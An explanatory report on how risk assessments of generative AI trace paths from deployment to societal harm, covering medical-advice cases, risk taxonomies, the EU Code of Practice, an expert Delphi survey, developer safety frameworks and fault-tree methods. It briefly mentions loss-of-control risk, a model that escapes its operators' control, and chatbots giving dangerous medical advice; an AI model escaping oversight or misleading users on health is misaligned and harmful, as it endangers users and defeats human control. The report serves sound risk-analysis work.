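# The near-term societal risks of generative AI models and how risk assessments trace the paths to harm

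## What a risk assessment of a generative model is

A generative model is an AI model that produces text, images, audio, video or computer code, usually in reply to a request in ordinary language. The best known are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A risk assessment of a generative model describes how its use could harm people, institutions or the environment, how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, so that someone can decide whether to release the model and on what terms. Engineers have long assessed reactors and aircraft this way. The practice is still new for generative models, and much of what is called risk assessment leaves out part of this analysis.

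### Models, products and deployment

Developers train a generative model by running software that processes very large amounts of text or other data and adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs fit the training goal. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, and developers can explain only a little of why a model gives one answer and not another. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research prepared with nominees from more than 30 countries, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models that can perform many kinds of task. Most of the models that matter for societal risk are general-purpose. For example, a model sold for drafting contracts will also answer a question about chest pain, whether or not its developer intended it for medical use.

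People usually use a model through a product, which adds the company's standing instructions, filters, web search, stored records and a screen to type into. One example is Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records, which CBS News covered in *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* in July 2026. Deployment means putting a model into use. A company can deploy a model through its own product, through an interface on which other developers build, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. It can change or withdraw a product, but it cannot recall published weights.

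Testing a model is different from testing a product built on it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 models by sending them short written cases through a developer interface, and found that they understated the urgency of roughly 6% of psychiatric emergencies. That figure doesn't reflect anything a consumer app adds or removes, and the additions can matter a good deal. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 US adults in its health app, compared a chatbot given minimal instructions with two versions of an agent built to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about as safe.

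### From a wrong answer to an injury

The case report *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride, which probably referred to uses such as cleaning. He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. In hospital he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the staff placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood bromide was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks.

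A hazard is a source of possible harm. In this story, the hazard is a model that will offer a chemical substitute without asking what it is for, and the harm is the man's poisoning. The path to harm is the series of events between them: the model answered, and the man trusted the answer, bought the chemical and ate it for months. A health warning in the answer might have interrupted this path, as might a question about his purpose or a chance conversation with a pharmacist. Risk combines the probability that a hazard ends in harm with the severity of that harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the difference between hazard and risk with the example of crossing an ocean. The hazard is the same, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard.

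The evidence on how far this harm can be attributed to the model is incomplete. The doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, the reply included bromide and carried no specific health warning, which makes his account plausible but doesn't confirm it. Attribution is more contested in the case of Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida who sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in the lungs almost killed him. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, the suit includes a message urging him to stay in his recliner, and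 his doctors thought that immobility had probably made the clots worse. Cases like these can show that a path to harm exists, but they give almost no idea of how often people are harmed this way.

They also leave open what would have happened otherwise. People poisoned themselves with bromide before chatbots existed, and they take bad advice from websites and relatives. The harm that would occur without the model is the baseline, and the harm the model adds is the marginal risk. To measure marginal risk, an assessor needs a comparison group. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included one in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked which health service they would need and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or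 Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

Fewer than 44.2% of the answers from chatbot users named the right service, but the control group did about as badly, so the experiment found no marginal risk on this measure. The chatbots did make users worse at naming a relevant condition, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

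A model can pose a serious hazard and still help people do better than they would with existing resources. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on consultation cases. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, mostly because the advice left something out. In a randomised study from the same project, 101 physicians performed better with AI assistance than with conventional resources. Physicians can presumably catch some of the errors that a patient at home would act on.

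### The three questions

Kaplan and Garrick, whose main examples came from nuclear power, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, s. Each scenario has a probability, p, and a measure of damage, x. The risk is then the whole list of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

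They formally define a hazard as the pairs of scenario and damage, without the probabilities. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, such a list might begin like this.

| What can happen | What bears on its probability | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| A person with an emergency reads that it can wait, and waits | Error rates in tests; how many people ask, and how many obey | Lasting injury or death |
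| A person with a minor complaint reads that it is urgent, and goes to hospital | The same, for errors in the other direction | Lost time and money; a more crowded hospital |
| A person swallows something harmful on a chatbot's suggestion | A few case reports | Poisoning |
| Something that nobody has put on the list | Experience so far without it | Unknown |

Kaplan and Garrick preferred "probability *and* consequence" to the common shorthand "probability times consequence", which they thought misleading. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, yet few governments would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted to represent risk as a curve. They ordered the scenarios by damage and, for each level of damage, added up the probabilities of all scenarios at least that bad. The curve shows the chance of a small loss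 and the chance of a catastrophe separately.

The last row of the table responds to critics of a large 1970s study of reactor safety, who said that any list of scenarios is finite and that they worried about whatever the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a category for everything else. They argued that its probability can be estimated like any other, since there is always one piece of evidence, namely that nothing in that category has happened yet. This evidence is weak for generative models, because a month without surprises after a model's release is much less reassuring than many years of operation without them.

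By "probability" they meant a degree of belief, which they distinguished from frequency, the count of how often something happens in repeated trials. They therefore thought that a shortage of data called for probabilities. An assessor of a new model nearly always has too little data, and has to say how uncertain the numbers are.

### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Developers publish many scores for their models on medical examinations, programming tasks and tests for dangerous knowledge. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at measuring capabilities like these. They write that a capability is a source of risk, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model. The risk model's output has to be in units of likelihood and harm.

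In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, models identified relevant medical conditions far more often on their own than participants did with their help. Given the full scenario, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversation with participants, the same models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, and participants included one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. Part of the loss came from what participants typed. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the needed information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither the models' scores on examination questions about the same conditions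 nor tests with simulated patients predicted these results.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks mostly begin with an already written-up case, so they skip the interview in which a doctor finds out what is wrong. Bengio and colleagues see the same pattern across many fields and call it an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

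Even a realistic error rate covers only one step on the path to harm. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged 5% to 13% of chatbot responses to real patient questions unsafe. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice on when to seek care, cites a study in which ChatGPT Health understated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. These figures differ partly because the studies used different questions, systems and definitions of failure. To estimate the probability that a user comes to harm, an assessor would also need to know how many people with an emergency ask a chatbot, how many follow the reply, how many would have waited anyway, and how often the delay does damage. The trial by Bean and colleagues cannot show how often delay does damage, because its participants were not ill. It also tested models from 2024, and the researchers thought it unclear whether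 newer ones would do better with real users.

### Who assesses, and for what decision

Developers assess their own models to decide whether to release them and with which safeguards. They have the best access to the models but also a stake in the result. Regulators want to know whether a developer has met its legal duties and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Touzet and colleagues outline one division of labour, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models and advise ministers. Academic researchers run the experiments on which the other assessors rely. Civil society groups work on methods, as Touzet's organisation SaferAI does, or collect reports of harm, as the AI Incident Database did with the bromide case. Courts may become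 assessors too, since Winters has asked for a halt to ChatGPT Health as well as for damages.

What a risk assessment must contain depends on the decision it informs. Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available option, once costs and benefits are counted. A health service considering a chatbot for patients therefore has to compare it with what those patients do now, which may be using a search engine or waiting a long time on the telephone.

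### Three ways harm arises

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by origin. In malicious use, a person deliberately uses the model to do harm, as when a scammer generates a video of a well-known doctor to sell a fake cure. In a malfunction, the model fails someone who meant no harm, as in the bromide case.

The remaining origin is widespread use, where many uses that are each nearly harmless add up to harm. In the study cited in *CARE-Bench*, ChatGPT Health overstated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. One needless clinic visit does little harm, but millions could delay care for people who need it. No one has shown that this happens, and Bean and colleagues found no significant sign that chatbot users judged their cases more urgent than the control group did, but they advised health services to watch for it. Testing single answers would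 miss the problem. Bengio and colleagues call risks from widespread deployment "systemic", a word EU law uses instead for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

### Time frame and scale

"Near-term" means roughly the next five years. This period covers the models now in use and leaves time for several generations of larger successors, but it is short enough that today's evidence about users, products and institutions remains somewhat relevant. Progress over the period is uncertain, and the scenarios to 2030 in the report by Bengio and colleagues range from stagnation to acceleration.

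In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If one in a million of them were harmed each week, that would be 1,200 people. Use varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Health questions are a common use. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 32% of American adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year.

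OpenAI counted more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for office tasks and programming, and 2.5 million businesses using its products, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. These figures probably understate AI use at work, because many employees use the ordinary chatbot and the figures exclude OpenAI's competitors.

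### The order of work

An assessor begins by choosing which risks to cover, since no team can follow every possible harm. For each risk, the assessor traces the steps from deployment to harm, then estimates how likely each step is and how large the loss would be. Those estimates describe current models and current use, so the assessor next extends them to models that are more capable and reach more people. The assessor then checks the results against recorded incidents and data on real use, and often has to redraw a path. After these checks, the estimates go to whoever must decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

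## Which societal risks an assessment should cover

Assessors don't estimate the probability of a harm that isn't on their list, so the choice of risks shapes all the work that follows. Researchers, governments and companies have published dozens of lists of AI risks. They disagree about which harms to include and, less openly, about what the lists are for.

### The main lists

Many current lists resemble one that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) summarises its risk areas as discrimination and toxicity, information hazards (such as leaks of private data), misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and automation and environmental harms. Language models at that time mostly continued text they were given,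 and none of these areas covers a model that acts on its own and escapes its operators' control.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a much larger collection. It gathers 1,612 risks from 65 existing lists and sorts them into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The domains divide into 24 subdomains. Misinformation, for example, has one subdomain for individual false statements and another for the gradual loss of a shared understanding of reality.

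The collection shows gaps in the older lists. On average, a list mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete mentioned 19. About three quarters of the lists covered socioeconomic and environmental harms, but only 46% covered misinformation and 16% covered the loss of a shared reality.

Slattery and colleagues also coded each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it (entity), whether the harm is an expected result of pursuing a goal (intent), and whether it arises before or after deployment (timing). Following how the original lists described the risks, they coded 41% as caused by AI systems and 39% by humans, 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and 62% as arising after deployment and 13% before it. The rest in each category were ambiguous. These percentages describe how people write about AI risk and don't show how often each kind of harm occurs.

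The coding is useful because the same harm can have several causes. A false claim about a vaccine may come from a propagandist who deliberately generates it with a model, or from a chatbot's mistake. Measures that stop the propagandist won't prevent the mistake, so an assessor needs to treat the two as separate risks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote a shorter list for organisations that build or use generative AI. Its 2024 guidance, NIST AI 600-1, names twelve risks, including "confabulation" (confident false statements), data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias, intellectual property and "information integrity", which includes disinformation. Job loss is not on this list either. The agency included only risks for which some evidence already existed and left out speculative ones about future systems.

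Bengio and colleagues chose almost the opposite focus for the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026. They concentrated on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do and where the science is least developed. The report covers eight topics: criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, labour markets, and human autonomy. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, which were all in the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues omitted these harms to complement other assessments, including one by a UN scientific panel, not because they thought them unimportant.

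### How the EU's Code selects risks

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, combines a broad list of risks with a narrow one. Signatories start from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The examples include risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power, false content and non-consensual intimate images.

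A company uses these to compile the risks that its model could pose, then decides which of them are "systemic" in the EU's legal sense. It must also assess four specified risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. A propaganda campaign fits this description, but a chatbot that accidentally gives the wrong date for an election does not. Uuk and colleagues list harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks in the preamble to the AI Act, but they are not among the four that the Code specifies.

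For every other risk, signatories consider three essential characteristics and six contributing ones. The table below applies them to misinformation (false content of any origin) and to job loss. The answers are judgements, and a company could defend different ones.

| Characteristic | Misinformation | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Essential: specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Doubtful for ordinary false text, which people and older models also produce; more plausible for long, personalised persuasion | Plausible for jobs made up of long or difficult tasks; doubtful for routine writing |
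| Essential: significant impact on the EU market, through reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society | Plausible, through reach and through damage to democratic debate | Yes, if the losses are large |
| Essential: can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products built on it | Yes: every product built on a model can repeat its errors | Yes: many employers can adopt products built on one model |
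| Contributing: grows with capability | Mixed: better models may make fewer mistakes but write more convincing lies | Yes |
| Contributing: grows with reach | Yes | Yes |
| Contributing: can happen fast enough to outpace a response | Yes: a fake can spread within hours | Usually not: firms change their hiring over months or years |
| Contributing: can set off other risks | Yes: distrust can weaken the response to an epidemic | Plausible: lost wages reduce spending and tax revenue |
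| Contributing: hard or impossible to reverse | A single claim is easy to correct, but lost trust is hard to rebuild | Hard for workers whose skills lose their value; the wider economy may adjust |
| Contributing: a few actors can cause disproportionate harm | Yes for organised campaigns, no for everyday errors | Mostly no: thousands of employers make the decisions |

The requirement about the most advanced models causes the most trouble. The AI Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown. Read literally, this definition could exclude a risk once cheaper models catch up, even though more people could then cause the harm. Misinformation is the obvious candidate for exclusion.

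Job loss more plausibly has all three essential characteristics, but its present effects are small. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, only signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in some exposed occupations, such as writing. It would still be difficult for a company to justify leaving job loss out, because signatories also accept a precautionary principle, under which they should take account of where current rates of adoption and technical progress are leading.

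The Code has no scoring rule for the contributing characteristics, so two careful companies could produce different lists of risks from the same evidence. Only the four specified risks are certain to appear on both lists.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts which risks were the most serious. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The questions covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository, which had by then grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Participants rated severity only for risks they knew something about, and between 34 and 163 experts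 rated each risk.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Written descriptions defined each level in ten areas, from physical injury to privacy. Substantial harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or something like the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once for a "business as usual" future without further AI-specific mitigations, and once for a future in which governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

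Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
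| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

"False information" here covers only content that AI systems get wrong inadvertently, since deliberate disinformation was a separate item. The order of the five means little because their average severity scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5.

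Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but all 24 kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%: the two shown at 12% in the table, plus concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The business-as-usual figure for inequality and unemployment was presumably somewhat higher. One participant said this risk persists because inequality is deeply rooted in economies and societies, and because automation can remove jobs while enriching the owners of AI systems.

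These figures need careful handling because they are averages of personal degrees of belief that nobody has checked against outcomes. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, who have no record as forecasters, and they cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. They also report that the panel's judgements agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of about ten, which offers only limited reassurance about an estimate of 12.8%.

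Self-selection may have pushed the numbers up. Some participants nominated themselves, and of the 826 experts whom the researchers could track from invitation to response, 163 took part. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Among participants who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, so the results may miss harms that are more visible elsewhere.

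The severity levels are also uneven. A million workers who each lost $50,000 a year for two years would together lose $100 billion. That would be serious, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths. The $100 billion level was also described as "economic collapse", which suggests something far larger. Experts who expected the same future could therefore give very different answers about unemployment, depending on whether they went by the number or the description. The scale also had a gap, since severe financial loss ended at $10 billion and catastrophic loss began at $100 billion.

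One participant asked whether the researchers wanted the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. Only the difference is a marginal risk, but some experts may have estimated the total. Adding the 24 probabilities would also be wrong because the categories overlap, catastrophes in one area could cause catastrophes in another, and the researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

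The order differed when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most. Disinformation and influence, chosen by 22.1%, came close behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and concentration of power (23.5%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth here but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

The study is a good reason to include false information and unemployment in an assessment, but a much weaker reason to use the 12.8% or 11% figure in a calculation.

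### What developers' frameworks cover

Developers decide when a model needs stronger safeguards before release by using their own safety frameworks, which cover far fewer risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first version, from 2023, also tracked persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

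OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and it must be measurable with tests. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

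Persuasion fits these criteria awkwardly. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes someone's mind, but getting from that measurement to an estimate of severe harm would take many more steps. Mass persuasion might well be net new in its scale and cost. An election won by deception would be hard to undo, though it is unclear how to express the damage in deaths or dollars.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

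Manipulation has since returned to OpenAI's published commitments, but in a weaker form. In May 2026, the company released its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU. The framework covers the same four risks as the Code. OpenAI sets out capability tiers and estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but does neither for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

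The company's reason is that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing beforehand. This has some merit, because a test of the model alone can't distinguish a persuasive article about a tax that a student writes for a debate from the same article posted by a thousand fake accounts, which may be part of a covert campaign. But monitoring begins only after the model is in use, and a developer cannot monitor people who have downloaded the weights. Relying on monitoring also leaves the people who decide on a release without an estimate of the risk they are accepting.

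None of these frameworks has a category for unemployment, biased decisions or emotional dependence. These harms therefore don't trigger the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires, although OpenAI says its other safety work addresses many harms below the framework's bar for severity.

### A narrow list or a broad one

The best argument for a narrow list is that an assessment should cover risks a developer can act on. In a framework like OpenAI's, test results determine what the company must do. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards before release. If it reaches a "Critical" one, the company must stop further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be enough. Rules this strict require tests that people trust. No test before release could establish how many people a model will put out of work, because that depends on wages, employers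 and what rival models can do. Withholding a single model would also achieve little if competitors sold a similar one. And a team that has to report on thirty risks may examine all of them superficially, including the few that could kill thousands of people.

Supporters of a broad list can reply that a harm can be large even if nobody has a test for it. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable excludes many slow harms, however large they become. Three of the five risks that the Delphi panel still put above 10% after mitigations (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power) are not among the company's tracked categories. A developer that writes its own list also has little incentive to include harms that fall on other people. The panel judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments to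 be the most responsible for dealing with them.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) go furthest in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They want no model released without a standardised assessment of its environmental and systemic effects, with the social benefits weighed against the environmental harms.

The broad side seems right about which risks to list, and the narrow side seems right about the strictest release rules. A company can keep a few firm thresholds for the risks it can test and assess the others by different means, such as monitoring after release. A government or research institute that looks at all models together is the natural assessor for unemployment. Difficulty measuring a risk is a reason to choose a different method or assessor, but a poor reason to drop the risk without comment. An assessor that leaves one out needs only a sentence to explain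 why and say who else is covering it, as Bengio and colleagues did for bias and privacy.

### Five risks that narrow lists omit

Bias can cause harm when an employer uses a model to rank job applications. If the model was trained on text that describes some groups less often or less favourably, it may rank their applications lower, and a recruiter may then read only the top of the list. If many employers use the same model, the same people may lose out repeatedly. One Delphi participant noted that the people most exposed are those who don't get the job or the loan, and they may never have used the system. The marginal risk depends on how biased the recruiters were without the model.

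A privacy harm may begin when a model memorises personal details from its training data and repeats them to a stranger. A model can also correctly infer something sensitive, such as an illness, from posts that never mention it. Someone then has to use the information, perhaps to steal an identity or turn down a tenant. This last step is the least visible because the victim rarely learns where the information came from. An ordinary search may also have revealed much of it, so the assessment's baseline should include what such a search would find.

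Loss of skills takes longer to appear. A junior lawyer who lets a model write every first draft gets less practice at drafting. The drafts stay good, so nobody notices a problem until the model makes a serious error and the lawyer can't recognise it. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. This evidence concerns individuals, and it is unknown how far a whole profession could lose its competence in this way.

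Generative AI can concentrate power because few organisations can afford to build a leading system. Developing one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Other businesses and public bodies come to depend on those few organisations, which use their profits to build the next generation of models and gain political influence over the rules. Saeri and colleagues also describe a more speculative path. Ordinary people have some power because economies and states need their work and consent, and workers can strike. If AI takes over enough of that work, striking becomes ineffective. The early steps are visible today, but the later ones are supported mostly by argument.

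AI harms the environment directly through the electricity, water and minerals that data centres and chips require. Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019 despite gains in efficiency, according to company figures that Schön and colleagues cite. They also trace an indirect path with three stages. First, structural conditions such as market pressure and weak regulation shape how companies develop AI. Mechanisms such as the "rebound effect" then amplify the damage. This effect occurs when efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, so the saving shrinks or disappears. If AI lowered the cost of extracting oil, for example, producers might extract more. The last stage is observable harm to climate, water supplies or wildlife. Schön and colleagues base this framework on a literature review and six interviews, and they acknowledge that corporate secrecy and rapid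 technical change prevent precise estimates. An assessor could attribute some of the direct harm to a particular model if its developer published the energy use. The indirect harm comes from many models and industries at once, and nobody yet has a good way to divide it among them.

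## How a path from deployment to harm is drawn

After listing a risk, an assessor has to explain how a deployed model could bring it about. A claim such as "chatbots could undermine elections" leaves out who does what, so nobody can test it or see where to intervene. According to Touzet and colleagues, a usable scenario includes the hazard that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the safeguards that may work or fail, and the resulting harm.

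In an invented case, a US state changes its voter registration deadline from 20 October to 10 October. A woman who has just moved there asks a chatbot when she has to register, and it gives her the old date.

### Building the scenario

The assessor first picks a harm that someone could recognise if it happened, such as an eligible voter being unable to vote because she tried to register too late. A wrong answer from the model doesn't qualify on its own, and "damage to democracy" is too vague to check. A changed election result would be a different scenario, because the lost votes would also have to outnumber the winning margin and lean towards one side.

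The next step is to identify the actors and targets. Here the actors are the voter, the model's developer, the company that runs the app (which may not be the developer) and the state's election office, and none of them is attacking another. In a deliberate version, someone would publish pages with a false date for chatbots to find, and the target might be the voters of one district. That version needs its own path because an attacker can replace a page that the developer blocks, which wouldn't happen with a page that is merely outdated.

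The assessor then lists the steps, with what must be true at each and who could intervene.

| Step | What must be true | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| The voter asks a chatbot for the deadline | She prefers it to the state's website | The election office, by writing to new residents |
| The chatbot answers "20 October" | It relies on an old date from its training, or finds an outdated page | The developer, by having it fetch dates from an official source |
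| She accepts the answer | Nothing on the screen prompts her to check | The app's operator, by showing the official date beside the answer |
| She lets 10 October pass | No letter, friend or news report corrects her in time | The election office, local media and campaigns |
| She tries to register on 15 October, and the office turns her away | The state offers no later way to register | The legislature, by allowing registration on election day |

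The middle column matters most, since each entry is a claim that someone can check. For example, an experiment could measure how often people verify a date. The last column shows that the AI companies control only part of the path.

### The case as an event tree

An event tree starts from one initiating event and follows it forwards in time. The analyst supplies that event and a list of safeguards that may work or fail, or later events that may or may not happen, and gets a set of possible outcomes.

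```
The chatbot gives a deadline that is ten days too late
├─ The app shows the official date beside the answer
│     → she registers in time
└─ The app does not
   ├─ Someone else tells her the right date by 10 October
   │     → she registers in time
   └─ Nobody does
      ├─ The state allows registration on election day
      │     → she votes, after some trouble
      └─ The state does not
            → she cannot vote
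```

Only one of the four endings is the harm the assessor chose, and the others include near misses. If many voters avoid that harm only because of a friend's remark, the app has a problem even though all of them voted. The order of the branches also shows when a safeguard has to act. For example, a correction on 11 October comes too late.

The tree simplifies a good deal. It treats every voter who sees the official date as believing it, and it has no branch for someone who half believes the chatbot. It also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no questions can produce 1,024 endings. And because the tree starts with the chatbot's wrong answer, it doesn't show what caused that answer.

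### The same case as a fault tree

A fault tree works backward from the harm, called the top event. The analyst asks what could have caused it, then what could have caused those causes. They join causes with an AND gate if all of them must be present, or with an OR gate if any one is enough.

```
She cannot vote because she tried to register too late
AND
├─ She has the wrong deadline in mind
│  OR
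│  ├─ The chatbot relied on its training
│  │  AND
│  │  ├─ A: the model learned the old date
│  │  └─ B: the chatbot did not look for a newer one
│  ├─ C: the chatbot searched and repeated an outdated page
│  └─ D: a friend, a post or an old leaflet misled her
├─ E: nobody corrects her by 10 October
└─ F: the state allows no later registration
```

With a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the tree becomes a formula:

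Top event = (A·B + C + D)·E·F

Multiplying out the expression gives the combinations ABEF, CEF and DEF. These are the minimal cut sets, which the University of Nottingham's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines as minimal lists of failures that are necessary and sufficient to cause the top event. If any failure in a set is missing, the harm doesn't happen by that route.

The cut sets contain information that the event tree lacks. DEF involves no chatbot, so it belongs to the baseline. E and F appear in every set, so election-day registration would protect voters no matter what had misled them. Making the chatbot search for the current date would block ABEF but could make CEF more common, because a chatbot that searches more often has more chances to find an outdated page.

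The fault tree, in turn, leaves out near misses and any other consequences the wrong answer might have. For example, the voter may pass the date on to relatives, or stop trusting the election office after it turns her away. Analysts of complex systems therefore often combine the two trees, as Touzet and colleagues describe. The event tree shows the sequence of events, and a fault tree under each safeguard shows how that safeguard could fail.

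An analyst who uses gates must also specify exactly how the causes combine. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. Its branches are convincing fakes AND a failure of human oversight to detect them OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. Under the usual rule that AND is applied before OR, targeted delivery alone would destabilise the election, even if there were no fakes to deliver. They presumably meant that the campaign needs undetected fakes and at least one of the two ways to spread them.

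### Bow-ties and failure modes

A bow-tie diagram puts one critical event in the middle, with a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right. Safeguards appear as barriers across the lines. If the critical event is the chatbot's wrong answer, the left side shows the old training data and the outdated page, and the right side shows the lost vote, the wasted trip and the misinformed relatives. The diagram fits on one page and is easy to discuss with people who aren't risk analysts. But it has room for only one critical event, and its barriers can look independent when they aren't. For example, an official date in the app and a reminder letter would both fail if the election office's database were wrong.

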